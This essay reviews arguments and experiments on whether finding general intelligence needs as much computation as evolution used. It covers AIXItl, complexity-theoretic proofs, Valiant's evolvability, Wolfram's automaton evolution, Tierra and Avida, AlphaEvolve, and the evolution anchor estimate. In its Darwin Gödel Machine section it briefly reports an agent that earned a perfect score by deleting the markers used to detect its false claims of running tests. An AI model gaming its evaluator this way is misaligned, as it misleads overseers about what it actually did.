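In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defines AIXI, an idealised agent with a simple design. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also constructs a limited version called AIXItl.

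1. List every program up to l bits long, and keep those for which a proof of limited length shows that the program never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. At each turn, run all the remaining programs for at most t steps each.
3. Take the action recommended by the program that claims the highest reward.

Hutter proves that, by a formal standard based on claimed rewards, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within those limits whose claims have such a proof. If a human-level program is among them, AIXItl matches it. AIXItl takes about t × 2^l steps to choose each action, plus an even larger number of steps, taken only once, to check proofs. If the smallest suitable program were a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes, 2^l would be about 10^301,030.

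Hutter says this reduces the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". He then raises a possible obstacle that he considers more serious than the idea that brains rely on physics no computer can simulate. It involves Ω, the "number of wisdom", which is the probability that a universal computer eventually halts if coin tosses supply its program. Anyone who knew the first n binary digits of Ω could determine whether each program of up to n bits ever halts. They would run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that halt until the total reached the known digits. Any program of n bits or fewer still running then will never halt, because halting would push the total too high. The time needed to compute these digits from scratch grows faster than any computable function of n.

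Hutter suggests that evolution, with its enormous computational power, could have coded "something like Ω" into human genes, where it now guides our reasoning. If so, intelligence may be complicated, and even a cleverly designed short program could progress towards it too slowly.

The comparison can't be taken literally, because evolution did a finite amount of computation and could have found very few digits of Ω. The digits would also be almost useless to an animal, since extracting an answer from them takes so long. Bennett notes that Ω is shallow and algorithmically random for this reason, although it determines the answers to so many hard questions. A more plausible version of Hutter's suggestion is that genes store results that took a lot of computation to find but are quick to apply. Bennett calls an object like this "wise", meaning that it is deep and that a large family of other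 deep objects are shallow relative to it. On this reading, Hutter's worry is that intelligence is deep.

Hutter also mentions a remedy. Since evolution has already happened, we could add information from our genes or brain structure to an AI system. He regards this as a failure of the theory, because the important part would have come from outside it. In the 2003 version, he concludes that nobody could then derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition of AI. In the earlier version, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he concludes more strongly that a simple formal definition would be impossible. The weaker conclusion seems right, since AIXI could still define intelligence even if evolution had stored valuable shortcuts in our genes.

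Neither conclusion is much of a setback for an engineer, because a machine can rely on borrowed information and still work. Hutter presents the whole passage as a possibility and gives no evidence that genes contain such a store.

### An easy module and a hard one

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post by Squark on the online forum LessWrong, develops a similar worry into a theory of human origins. The post treats building AGI as an optimisation problem, in which the task is to find a program that scores highly on some measure of intelligence. Squark conjectures that the difficulty of this task grows exponentially with program length.

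The post measures difficulty by Levin complexity, the smallest value of L + log T over all programs that produce a given object, where L is the program's length in bits and T is its running time. This predicts how many steps a blind search would need, because trying all programs in order of this sum takes roughly 2^(L + log T) steps. For example, if the best program for generating an AGI design were 50 bits long and ran for about a billion (2^30) steps, the search would take around 2^80 steps, or about 10^24. Each additional ten bits would multiply the number of steps by about a thousand.

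Squark argues by analogy that AGI has high Levin complexity. Complexity theory seems to rule out "magic wands", single efficient methods that solve every problem in some large class, and AGI resembles one because people could delegate any problem to it. Squark also compares AGI to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every program consistent with the data. With a limit of T steps per program, this method takes time proportional to T × 2^T.

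If designing intelligence is so hard, evolution's success needs explaining. Squark attributes it to luck. In an infinite universe, even a wildly improbable event happens somewhere, and observers can only find themselves in the places where intelligence evolved. The resulting bias is called an observation selection effect.

The post divides intelligence into two modules to make this fit the fossil record. Module E is easy, meaning that ordinary natural selection can improve it, while module H is hard and contains most of the complexity. In this account, our ancestors first had an early E working with a crude substitute for H. Then H appeared by pure chance in a chimp-like ancestor, and selection rapidly adapted E to use it. The short interval between chimp-like apes and humans is therefore unsurprising, because it covers only the easy work that came after H. Squark admits that the account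 would be less plausible if another necessary part of E had evolved just before H, and considers hands the best candidate for such a part. But hands are roughly 100 million years old, which seems to Squark old enough to avoid a suspicious coincidence.

The argument implies that engineers will have to reverse-engineer the brain. They might improve E while keeping the human H, or extract H and write a new E around it. Since nobody could design a better H, superhuman intelligence would be limited to what a better E can achieve. Squark expects this work to take a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

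Several commenters objected to the mathematics. One pointed out that a problem can be intractable for very large cases but easy at the sizes that matter. Squark agreed that human-level AGI might be feasible even if the conjecture is true. Another commenter argued that running time barely matters in Levin complexity because only its logarithm counts, so a search lasting 2^100 years adds only about 160 bits, far less than a program of several kilobytes. The same commenter noted that a short program could postpone the search by returning an "AGI" that begins by searching for a better version of itself. Squark replied that the measure of intelligence accounts for running time, so a program that starts so slowly would not count as AGI. This answers the objection but makes the argument depend on the details of an intelligence measure that nobody has applied to humans.

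Other comments concerned biology. Dolphins, octopuses and some birds are fairly intelligent without being closely related to humans, so less of human intelligence needs to be explained by a unique lucky step. One commenter observed that a genome, however improbable its origin, repeatedly builds an intelligent brain, and researchers could study that process. Another objected that if the step from worm to chimp is easy and the step from chimp to human is hard, machines should master animal skills first. At the time, programs could beat people at chess but couldn't reliably tell a cat from a dog. Machines have since become good at recognising images, so the best example for this objection no longer holds.

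Squark later called the post's treatment of luck "unforgivably oversimplified" and was more confident that the hard step existed than about where it came. The step had to lie beyond what AI software could do at the time. This makes the hypothesis testable to some extent, since each new ability that engineers produce without copying H from a brain leaves fewer abilities that could depend on H.

### A theorem about learning from data

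Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) offer a proof, rather than analogies like Squark's, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has as much error-free data on human behaviour as she wants and can use any possible machine learning method. They claim that she still cannot produce a human-like AI in a feasible amount of time.

They call her task AI-by-Learning. She can draw samples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with a behaviour that a person might show in it. She has to find an algorithm, no larger than a given size, that behaves in a human-like way in new situations drawn from D. The standard is very low, since the algorithm only has to behave appropriately noticeably more often than if it chose at random. Her method also doesn't have to find such an algorithm every time.

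The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, comes from Shuichi Hirahara's work on the complexity of learning programs. Its input is a size limit and a source of examples with yes-or-no labels. It is guaranteed that either some program within the limit labels every example correctly or none does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to determine which.

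If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. She would run the method on examples from the source and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program clearly beat chance, she would know that a perfect labeller exists. If repeated runs never produced such a program, she could conclude with high confidence that there is none. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast solution to it would also give fast solutions to every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that such a solution is impossible, although nobody has proved it.

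*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Michael Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the main problem with the proof, which is that it relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. The reduction works only if Dr. Ingenia's method succeeds on every source of examples that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, including artificial ones constructed to encode hard puzzles. But her actual task involves only human behaviour, which has one particular kind of distribution. A method that learns from human behaviour but fails on the artificial sources would meet her needs, yet the reduction could not use it.

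This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about AGI. The reduction doesn't depend on the data coming from people, so the same argument would "prove" that no machine can learn to label photographs noticeably better than chance. The theorem does show that no fast method can learn from every possible source of data, but fast methods could still exist for the sources we care about.

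Guerzhoy describes two barriers to repairing the proof. The first is defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human data are as hard to learn from as the artificial sources. The second is accounting for the inductive biases of particular learning systems, meaning the kinds of pattern a system tends to find first. A defender of the theorem could correctly reply that nobody has specified which regularities in human behaviour make it learnable, but a proof of intractability has to rule out such regularities.

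Even a repaired theorem would not fully support the search claim, which compares other methods with evolution. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including an evolutionary search through programs. If every method of learning from her data is intractable, then so is evolving a program to fit them. Like Squark's conjecture, the theorem would make natural selection's success puzzling, and it would give no reason to think that simulating evolution is the way to repeat that success.

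### When worst-case hardness matters

The essayist Gwern Branwen gives a more general reply in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which disputes the argument that AI will remain weak because the problems it must solve are intractable. The writer Ramez Naam had made this argument using examples from chemistry. Most of Branwen's reasons for rejecting it also apply to finding an intelligent program.

Like the limits on prediction, proofs of hardness typically concern exact answers in every case. Someone with a practical problem can use a randomised algorithm that occasionally fails, accept an answer slightly short of the best, or rely on features that their cases share. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but Gwern reports that researchers have found the best route through 85,900 locations, and a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the best possible length.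 Engineers can also change the problem, for example by fitting a self-driving car with laser sensors when cameras alone are not good enough.

Complexity theory also ignores constant factors by design. An engineer who found an intelligent program with a millionth of evolution's computation would have refuted the search claim, but complexity theory could still treat the two searches as equally hard because it only tracks how the required computation grows with problem size. Gwern notes that better code and specialised hardware can improve performance by several orders of magnitude without changing a problem's complexity class.

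A proof of worst-case hardness is therefore not enough to establish the search claim, but the search could still be hard, since some problems seem to be hard in nearly every case. Ciphers are the standard example, and one of Squark's commenters used them to make a related point. A short, fast program can generate a strong cipher's output, but people who lack the key can't predict that output, and a nearly correct key doesn't help them find the right one. Heuristics find good routes between cities because routes can be improved a little at a time. If programs can also be improved gradually, partial success will guide a search towards intelligence. Evolution's success is some evidence for this, unless it depended on the extraordinary luck that Squark proposes.

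### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant presents a theory of what can evolve through gradual improvement. He considers an organism that meets conditions described by n yes-or-no features, such as whether food is near or a predator is visible. Each condition x has a best response f(x), either +1 or −1. The organism's genome gives it a response r(x), and its performance is the average of f(x) × r(x) over the conditions it meets. An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

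In each generation, the current genome produces mutants, and each mutant's performance is estimated from a sample of experiences. If some mutants are noticeably better than the current genome, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that is about equally good replaces it. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process reliably reaches a score close to 1, whichever function in the class is the ideal one. The numbers of mutants, experiences and generations may grow no faster than a power of n and of the accuracy required.

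Valiant then compares this with learning from examples, in which a learner sees random conditions with the correct responses and must find a function that is right about nearly all new conditions. He proves that every evolvable class is also learnable in this sense, because the learner can use the examples to work out how each mutant would have scored, pick the winner, and repeat.

Some classes of responses can be learned from examples but cannot evolve in Valiant's model. Suppose the right response depends on whether an odd number of the features in some unknown subset are present. With 100 features there are about 10^30 possible subsets. If all combinations of features are equally likely, a guess based on any wrong subset is right exactly half the time, even if that subset differs from the correct one by a single feature. So mutants based on wrong subsets all score the same, and Valiant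 shows, using earlier work by Michael Kearns, that no other way of encoding the responses would let the class evolve. A learner can treat each example as an equation about which features belong to the subset, and slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to solve for all of them. This works only if the examples contain no errors, since nobody knows a fast method when some of the responses are wrong.

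Evolution in this model is weaker because selection uses little of the available information. An organism's number of offspring depends on its total performance across all conditions. If it responds well to 600 conditions and badly to 400, its descendants inherit no information about which 400 responses to change. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability is equivalent to a form of learning in which the learner finds out only how well a guess correlates with the right answers, without seeing any individual answer.

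Feldman later found that this restriction matters even for very simple rules. Suppose the right response is +1 exactly when every feature in some subset is present. A learner can start by assuming that all the features are required, then cross off any feature absent from an example whose correct response is +1. Feldman showed that no evolutionary process in Valiant's model can reliably acquire all such rules under every possible distribution of conditions.

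These results are evidence against the idea that evolution has a power other methods lack, but they don't by themselves show that AGI can be found with little computation. In the general proof, the learner succeeds by simulating evolution, so it may not save any computation. It can use less only where someone knows a better method for the particular class of functions, and nobody has identified a class that contains general intelligence. A class counts as "learnable" even if the computation required grows as a large fixed power of n, which could be impractical.

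The learner also needs information about which responses are correct. In evolution, the environment provides this information, because organisms that respond badly tend to leave fewer descendants. For some abilities, an engineer may be able to get it only from a simulated environment, which would make the environment claim relevant again.

Valiant's basic model also omits much of biology. The ideal function and the frequencies of different conditions stay fixed, whereas real organisms change one another's circumstances as they evolve. Genomes in the model mutate but do not recombine, and organisms do not learn during their lives. A class of functions is evolvable only if evolution succeeds reliably. If human intelligence appeared only through a freak accident, it might not belong to any evolvable class, and Valiant's theorem would not guarantee that a learner could find it.

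## Experiments with simulated evolution

Valiant's theorems describe what selection can reliably achieve when the ideal response is fixed in advance. Experiments can also test whether mutation and selection make progress when the only way to score a candidate is to run it. In Wolfram's recent experiments, they usually make progress, which counts against the view that irreducibility is a barrier to finding intelligent designs.

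### Wolfram's minimal model

Wolfram introduced his model in May 2024 in the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*. Each organism is a cellular automaton. Its rule stands for the genotype (the inherited instructions), and the pattern the rule grows from a single coloured cell stands for the phenotype (the resulting body). The cells have three colours, so a rule needs an entry for each of the 27 colour combinations of a cell and its two neighbours. Wolfram fixes one entry so that a white cell between white neighbours stays white. This leaves 26 free entries and about 2.5 trillion possible rules.

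A rule's fitness is the lifetime of its pattern, the number of steps before every cell is white. Patterns that never die out, which Wolfram compares to tumours, count as failures.

1. Start from the null rule, which turns every cell white immediately.
2. Pick one of the 26 entries at random and change it to one of the two other colours.
3. Grow the new pattern from a single cell.
4. Keep the change if the pattern eventually dies out and lives at least as long as the previous one. Otherwise, undo it.
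5. Go back to step 2.

The first improvement is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the starting cell is red and the third colour is blue. A mutation that turns a lone red cell blue raises the lifetime from one step to two, because the blue cell turns white at the next step. A mutation that keeps a lone red cell red makes the pattern last for ever, so the search rejects it.

Different runs reached lifetimes of 51, 107, 162 and 723 steps, mostly with intricate patterns that work in different ways. The best lifetime stayed the same for long stretches, then jumped, often because of a single mutation. In 100 separate runs, the search sometimes took a long time to improve but did not seem to get permanently stuck. Wolfram also tried combining the rules of two parents, as in sexual reproduction, and saw no substantial difference.

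The plateaus matter because the search keeps neutral mutations, which change the rule without changing the lifetime. One of the evolved rules used only 18 of its 26 entries to grow its pattern. The other eight could take any values, so 3^8 = 6,561 different rules produce the same pattern. A single mutation to any one of these rules can reach only 52 other rules. But if the search first drifts among all 6,561 and then changes one of the 18 entries in use, it can reach more than 200,000. When Wolfram accepted only mutations that increased the lifetime, the search took one step up from the null rule and stopped.

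### Mutation compared with trying everything

Wolfram (2025) notes in the journal version that some of these models are small enough to map every possible path of evolution. In one of them, cells have two colours, each cell's next colour depends on itself and two neighbours on each side, and the rule treats left and right alike. Wolfram ran all 524,288 such rules and found that 77,624 produce patterns with finite lifetimes, but only 77 of these patterns are distinct. The longest-lived lasts 65 steps.

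Starting from the null rule, mutation and selection can reach all but two of the 77 patterns. Every route to those two passes through a rule with a shorter or infinite lifetime, which the search would reject. The search can also take very indirect routes. In one run, it made 169 mutations to reach a pattern that nine could have produced.

If the rules don't have to be symmetric, there are about two billion of them, and evolution that starts from the null rule gets stuck. Starting from a single black cell, the only mutations that have any effect make that cell stay where it is or move sideways forever. A finite pattern requires two such changes at once. In *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, published in December 2024, Wolfram therefore started from a rule that already had two of these changes. Of the 2,407 patterns in the resulting map, 984 were dead ends, some with very short lifetimes.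 Only about 0.2% of the 606,081 paths led to a pattern with the longest lifetime, 308 steps. This suggests that evolution would rarely end in the same place twice, although 0.2% is not the chance of reaching such a pattern, because random mutation doesn't follow every path with equal probability.

The search also had trouble with more specific goals. When Wolfram asked for a lifetime of exactly 50 steps in the three-colour model, most of 100 runs got stuck at lifetimes close to 50, although rules that meet the goal exist. The search usually succeeded with four colours, even though there are then about 10^38 possible rules instead of a few trillion. A larger space contains more ways to avoid getting stuck, so the number of possible designs for an intelligent system is a poor guide to how hard it would be to find one.

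Wolfram calls mutation and selection "a dramatic shortcut", which is true compared with trying every rule. His four-colour search could have examined only a tiny fraction of the 10^38 possibilities. But comparing evolution with exhaustive search can't settle the search claim, which is about whether some other method could need much less computation than evolution.

### Does irreducibility help the search?

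Wolfram suspects that adaptive search succeeds because of irreducibility. If nobody can foresee what a changed rule will do without running it, the fitnesses of nearby rules will look more or less random. Each rule has many neighbours, so at least one of them is likely to be an improvement. Irreducibility still makes each test longer, since finding a pattern's lifetime requires growing it, and one three-colour pattern ran for 10,863 steps before dying out. But the length of each test is a separate problem from having to test an enormous number of candidates.

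Randomness can't be the whole explanation. If the fitnesses of a rule's 52 mutants were independent random draws, and the rule was already better than 999 out of every 1,000 rules, the chance that any mutant was better would be only about 5%. Neutral drift helps by providing new mutants, but Wolfram acknowledges that the search also needs enough regularity to guide it towards better rules.

Wolfram extended the idea to learning in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, using what he calls rule arrays. Each position in a rule array has its own rule at each step, chosen from a short list, unlike in an ordinary cellular automaton. These choices act like the adjustable weights in a neural network. To train the array, he changes one choice at random and keeps the change if the result is no further from the goal.

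In one experiment, Stephen Wolfram made random changes to a system that chose between cellular automaton rules 4 and 146, looking for a pattern that lasted exactly 50 steps. He found several solutions, most of them complicated and with no obvious mechanism. In another experiment, he trained an array to compute a simple function with a few jumps, which took 50,000 mutations.

Wolfram could also build a simple solution to the 50-step problem by hand. Under rule 4, a lone black cell stays black forever, whereas under rule 146 it turns white. The solution uses rule 4 everywhere except where the black cell will be at step 50, which uses rule 146. Mutation normally misses this solution, probably because a random change is unlikely to hit that one position, while many other changes bring the lifetime closer to 50.

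As with the string of 100 ones, someone who understands the problem can design a solution without a search, but the designed solution is not always better. Wolfram built a rule array by hand to compute the function behind rule 30. It was easy to follow but considerably larger than the solutions found by mutation.

Wolfram concludes that irreducibility will almost always "give us a way out" when an adaptive search seems stuck. His results only partly support this. When he trained rule arrays by always making the single best available change, the search for the same function quickly got stuck from almost any starting point. The arrays were presumably no less irreducible than before, so the way the search handled neutral and second-best changes must also matter. He also did not compare the arrays with systems that lack irreducibility. A search for a string of 100 ones involves no irreducibility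 and never gets stuck.

The experiments are better evidence that adaptive search can work despite irreducibility. Wolfram's evolved patterns may well be unpredictable, like rule 30, but he found them on ordinary computers.

### From toy goals to intelligence

Living for a long time is an undemanding goal. In November 2025, Wolfram published experiments with a wider range of goals in *What's Special about Life?*. In one, a four-colour automaton had to produce a row with three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. A successful run took about 4,000 mutations. Such a row is 101 cells long, so there are about 10^61 possible rows. There are only 10^38 rules, so the vast majority of rows cannot be produced by any rule.

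To make sure that some targets were achievable, Wolfram took them from the output of randomly chosen rules. The search readily found rules that reproduced simple-looking output, but when the output looked complicated, many errors typically remained after 10,000 steps. He concludes that adaptive evolution can't "break" computational irreducibility, and that biological evolution works because its goals are computationally simple. An organism has to survive and reproduce, but it doesn't have to match an intricate specification.

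Wolfram calls the typical number of mutations needed to reach a goal its mutational complexity. The search claim would be much stronger if general intelligence had a very high mutational complexity, but nobody has measured it. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, a goal that is simple to state, rather than intelligence as such. The number of mutations needed for intelligence to evolve under that goal depends on the environment and on which intermediate abilities are useful, and Wolfram's model includes neither.

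The experiments show that selection can produce intricate behaviour with little computation, but intricate behaviour isn't necessarily competent. His patterns don't perceive anything, learn or choose between actions. A rule with 26 entries is also tiny compared with the human genome, which has about three billion letters.

A fitness function can also reward results that work only in the conditions it tests. Wolfram asked for rows in which all four colours were equally common at step 50. Many solutions achieved this at step 50 but not at step 49 or 51, and changing one cell usually ruined them. When he also tested each candidate with a few cells changed, he got sturdier solutions, which tended to look simple. This problem would be much harder for anyone evolving a system for general intelligence, because the system would have to cope with situations the test did not include.

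### Tierra, Avida and open-ended evolution

Some older research tried to avoid fixed goals. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created in the early 1990s, small programs copy themselves inside a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first self-copying program but no fitness function, so the programs that spread were those that copied themselves successfully. Shorter programs soon appeared that could not reproduce alone and used their neighbours' copying instructions. Ray had not programmed these parasites, and other programs then evolved resistance to them.

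Tierra nevertheless failed to produce steadily more complex organisms. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* estimates the complexity of individual programs. Ray's original 80-instruction program scored about 70, while a much later one with 397 instructions scored about 34. The paper reports that Tierra and its successor Avida are both thought to adapt quickly to a fairly simple environment and then exhaust its possibilities.

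Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown designed the first version of Avida in 1993. Its organisms are programs that live on a grid and earn extra running time by performing tasks, such as calculating a logical operation on two numbers. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* criticises this arrangement because the organisms don't interact directly, so the experimenters have to impose tasks to keep evolution from stagnating. In Tierra, the other organisms provide the tasks.

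An Avida experiment that Richard Lenski and colleagues reported in 2003 showed how much the choice of rewards can matter. They studied the evolution of a logical operation that takes at least 19 instructions to perform. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded it alone. Some successful lineages passed through mutations that were harmful when they first appeared. Wolfram's rule, which never accepts a decline in fitness, would have rejected those mutations.

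These rewards lead to progress only while there are tasks left to learn. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) reports that the complexity of Avida organisms in a single niche rises and then levels off at a value set by the amount of information in the niche. Researchers call evolution open-ended if new forms keep appearing "rather than grinding to a halt", a definition by Tim Taylor quoted in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*. According to the same paper, Tierra did not meet this standard.

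This is some evidence for the environment claim, since a poor environment can stop progress. But an environment can be richer without realistic terrain and weather. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* describes a model in which an organism's fitness depends entirely on whether it can eat its neighbours and avoid being eaten. Every improvement by one organism changes the problem for others, and the paper argues that complexity could therefore keep growing. If such competition is enough, the simulated world could be far simpler than the Earth. So far, neither approach has produced anything close to an animal's range of abilities.

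### Why evolved software stayed simple

In 2018, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asked why programmers didn't evolve their software. He found no case in which anyone had evolved nontrivial software from scratch without human help, counting a program as nontrivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. The field's best results were usually optimised solutions to particular problems, such as circuit designs. According to one review he cited, evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

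In one of his modest examples, a system needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and about six million for one that printed "I love all humans". A search that edited the sentence directly and got credit for each correct letter would need only a few thousand tries. Programs are harder to evolve than sentences because one wrong instruction can stop a program from working, so a nearly correct program may get no credit.

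Yampolskiy considered several explanations. A fitness function for complex software might be as hard to write as the software itself, but he pointed out that human programmers manage with imperfect specifications. He also doubted that the problem was overly simple simulated environments, since computer viruses already inhabit the internet, which is highly complex. He thought a shortage of computing power was the most likely explanation, because natural evolution was estimated to have done far more computation than any existing machine could.

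That explanation seems incomplete. Viruses on the internet mostly don't mutate and reproduce in a way that would let selection improve them, so they are weak evidence of what a rich environment could do. Human programmers and today's language models also write nontrivial software with far less computation than evolution used. The poor record may therefore reflect the inefficiency of making random changes to code rather than a minimum amount of computation that every method needs. Yampolskiy's survey is good evidence against expecting a simple evolutionary algorithm to produce AGI on 2018 hardware, but it isn't enough to establish the search claim.

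### Could any algorithm capture evolution?

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a more radical objection, arguing that no algorithm can capture how organisms evolve. If they are right, more computing power won't help, because a simulation of evolution is itself an algorithm.

Roli and colleagues start from affordances, the opportunities that an object or situation offers to an organism. A screwdriver can turn a screw, but it can also open a paint tin, wedge a door or serve as a weapon. Nobody can list all its uses, and no rule lets us deduce the next use from the previous ones. Organisms keep finding new uses for what they have, including their own body parts, so evolution keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have specified beforehand. They argue that an algorithm, by contrast, works within a space of possibilities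 that its programmer has defined. It also lacks goals of its own, unlike an organism, which has to maintain itself to stay alive. They conclude that AGI is impossible within the algorithmic framework of current AI research.

A critic can accept that nobody could list all the uses of a screwdriver and still reject this conclusion, because a program can produce results that its author never listed. Ray did not write parasites into Tierra, but programs evolved that used other programs' instructions to copy themselves. Similarly, a physical simulation of a screwdriver would not need a list of uses. If the simulation got the shapes and forces right, a simulated creature could wedge a door with the screwdriver.

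Roli and colleagues could reply that Tierra's parasites only rearranged instructions from a set that Ray had fixed in advance. But chemistry also has a fixed set of elements and laws, at least on the usual scientific view, and organisms are arrangements of those elements. Showing that a simulation must leave something out would require identifying a step in evolution that no computation can reproduce accurately enough. The impossibility of listing affordances does not establish that such a step exists. Existing simulations have not remained open-ended, which is compatible with Roli and colleagues' view, but also with the simpler explanation that the simulated environments ran out of opportunities.

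Their argument also conflicts with the claim that AGI requires simulating evolution. If no algorithm captures evolution, simulating it would not produce AGI either, and people would have to build something that isn't purely algorithmic.

### Language models that propose the mutations

Since 2025, the most successful evolutionary searches for programs have replaced random mutation with suggestions from language models. Google DeepMind announced one such system, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each new version automatically. The system then repeats the following steps.

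1. Select some earlier programs from a database, along with their scores.
2. Ask a language model from Google's Gemini family to suggest changes to one of them.
3. Run the changed program through the evaluator.
4. Add promising programs to the database, where they can become parents of later ones.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Google DeepMind reported that, on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. The company also used it to schedule jobs better in its data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

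These systems use very few candidates by the standards of biological evolution. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, typically drew millions of suggestions from a language model, whereas AlphaEvolve could manage with thousands. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, introduced in September 2025, took about 150 attempts to improve on the best known way to pack 26 circles into a square. This suggests that better proposed changes can greatly reduce the amount of searching needed.

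The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2025, applies the same idea to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of versions, including some with low scores, because a weak version may later have a strong descendant. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The successful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files. The agents improved less when the researchers removed either the archive or the self-modification, so the evolutionary part of the design contributed to the improvement.

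Both systems differ from natural evolution because they draw on human work. Biological mutations occur regardless of whether they will be useful, whereas a language model trained on human writing and code suggests changes that people might consider sensible. The search also starts from a program that somebody wrote. In Bennett's terms, these systems copy logical depth from their surroundings, mostly from people. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves only the software around its language model, which stays fixed and got its intelligence from other methods.

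These results still count against the idea that a search by variation and selection needs about as much computation as natural evolution. They don't show that a similar search could find AGI, because they depend on an evaluator that is fast and hard to exploit. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they stopped falsely claiming to have run software tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the false claims.

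## How much computation evolution used and how lucky it was

The search claim compares every other method with evolution's search, so evaluating it requires an estimate of how much computation evolution used. The best-known estimate counts only the work of nervous systems and comes to about 10^41 FLOP (floating-point operations), about 200 trillion times as much as the largest AI training run with a published estimate as of September 2025. An engineer might need far less, because much of what evolution did had nothing to do with intelligence. But the estimate leaves out the environment in which animals evolved, and it assumes that one run of evolution is enough.

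### Counting neurons

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to replay the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They started with nervous systems because engineers can skip much of what came earlier. For example, a machine that runs on electricity doesn't need a metabolism, although a large share of natural selection may have acted on the chemistry of cells.

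In an evolutionary search, testing candidates usually takes more computation than producing them, and testing intelligence plausibly requires running each creature's brain. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons rather than organisms. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is generous, since most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to cover birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

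Replaying a billion years in one year means running these 10^25 neurons at a billion times their natural speed. The computer must therefore simulate 10^34 seconds of neuron activity every second. How many operations this takes depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs, and the models that Shulman and Bostrom cite differ by a factor of up to ten billion:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to replay evolution in a year | Total FLOP |
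|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Detailed model with many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end seems a thousand times too low. Their least demanding model uses about one operation per neuron per second, which gives 10^34 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^31 would require a model that uses a thousandth as many.

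The slip makes little difference to their conclusion that the computation was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer then reached 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that pace, 10^31 FLOP/s was about 100 years away and 10^34 FLOP/s about 120.

The total in the last column is more useful for comparisons, because it doesn't depend on how quickly the replay runs. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^34 FLOP/s for a year comes to 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

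### Cotra's evolution anchor

The most widely cited estimate of how much computation evolution used comes from *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The report uses several biological comparisons, or anchors, to guess how much computation training such a system would take. One of these, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution.

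Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes Cotra's estimate of how much computation evolution used. Animals diverged from other organisms about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra takes a population of about 10^21 nematodes (tiny worms) and assumes that each one's nervous system performs 10,000 FLOP/s, for a total of 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each would come to nearly as much, but for most of history there were far fewer humans. She therefore treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode, and multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP/s to get 10^41 FLOP.

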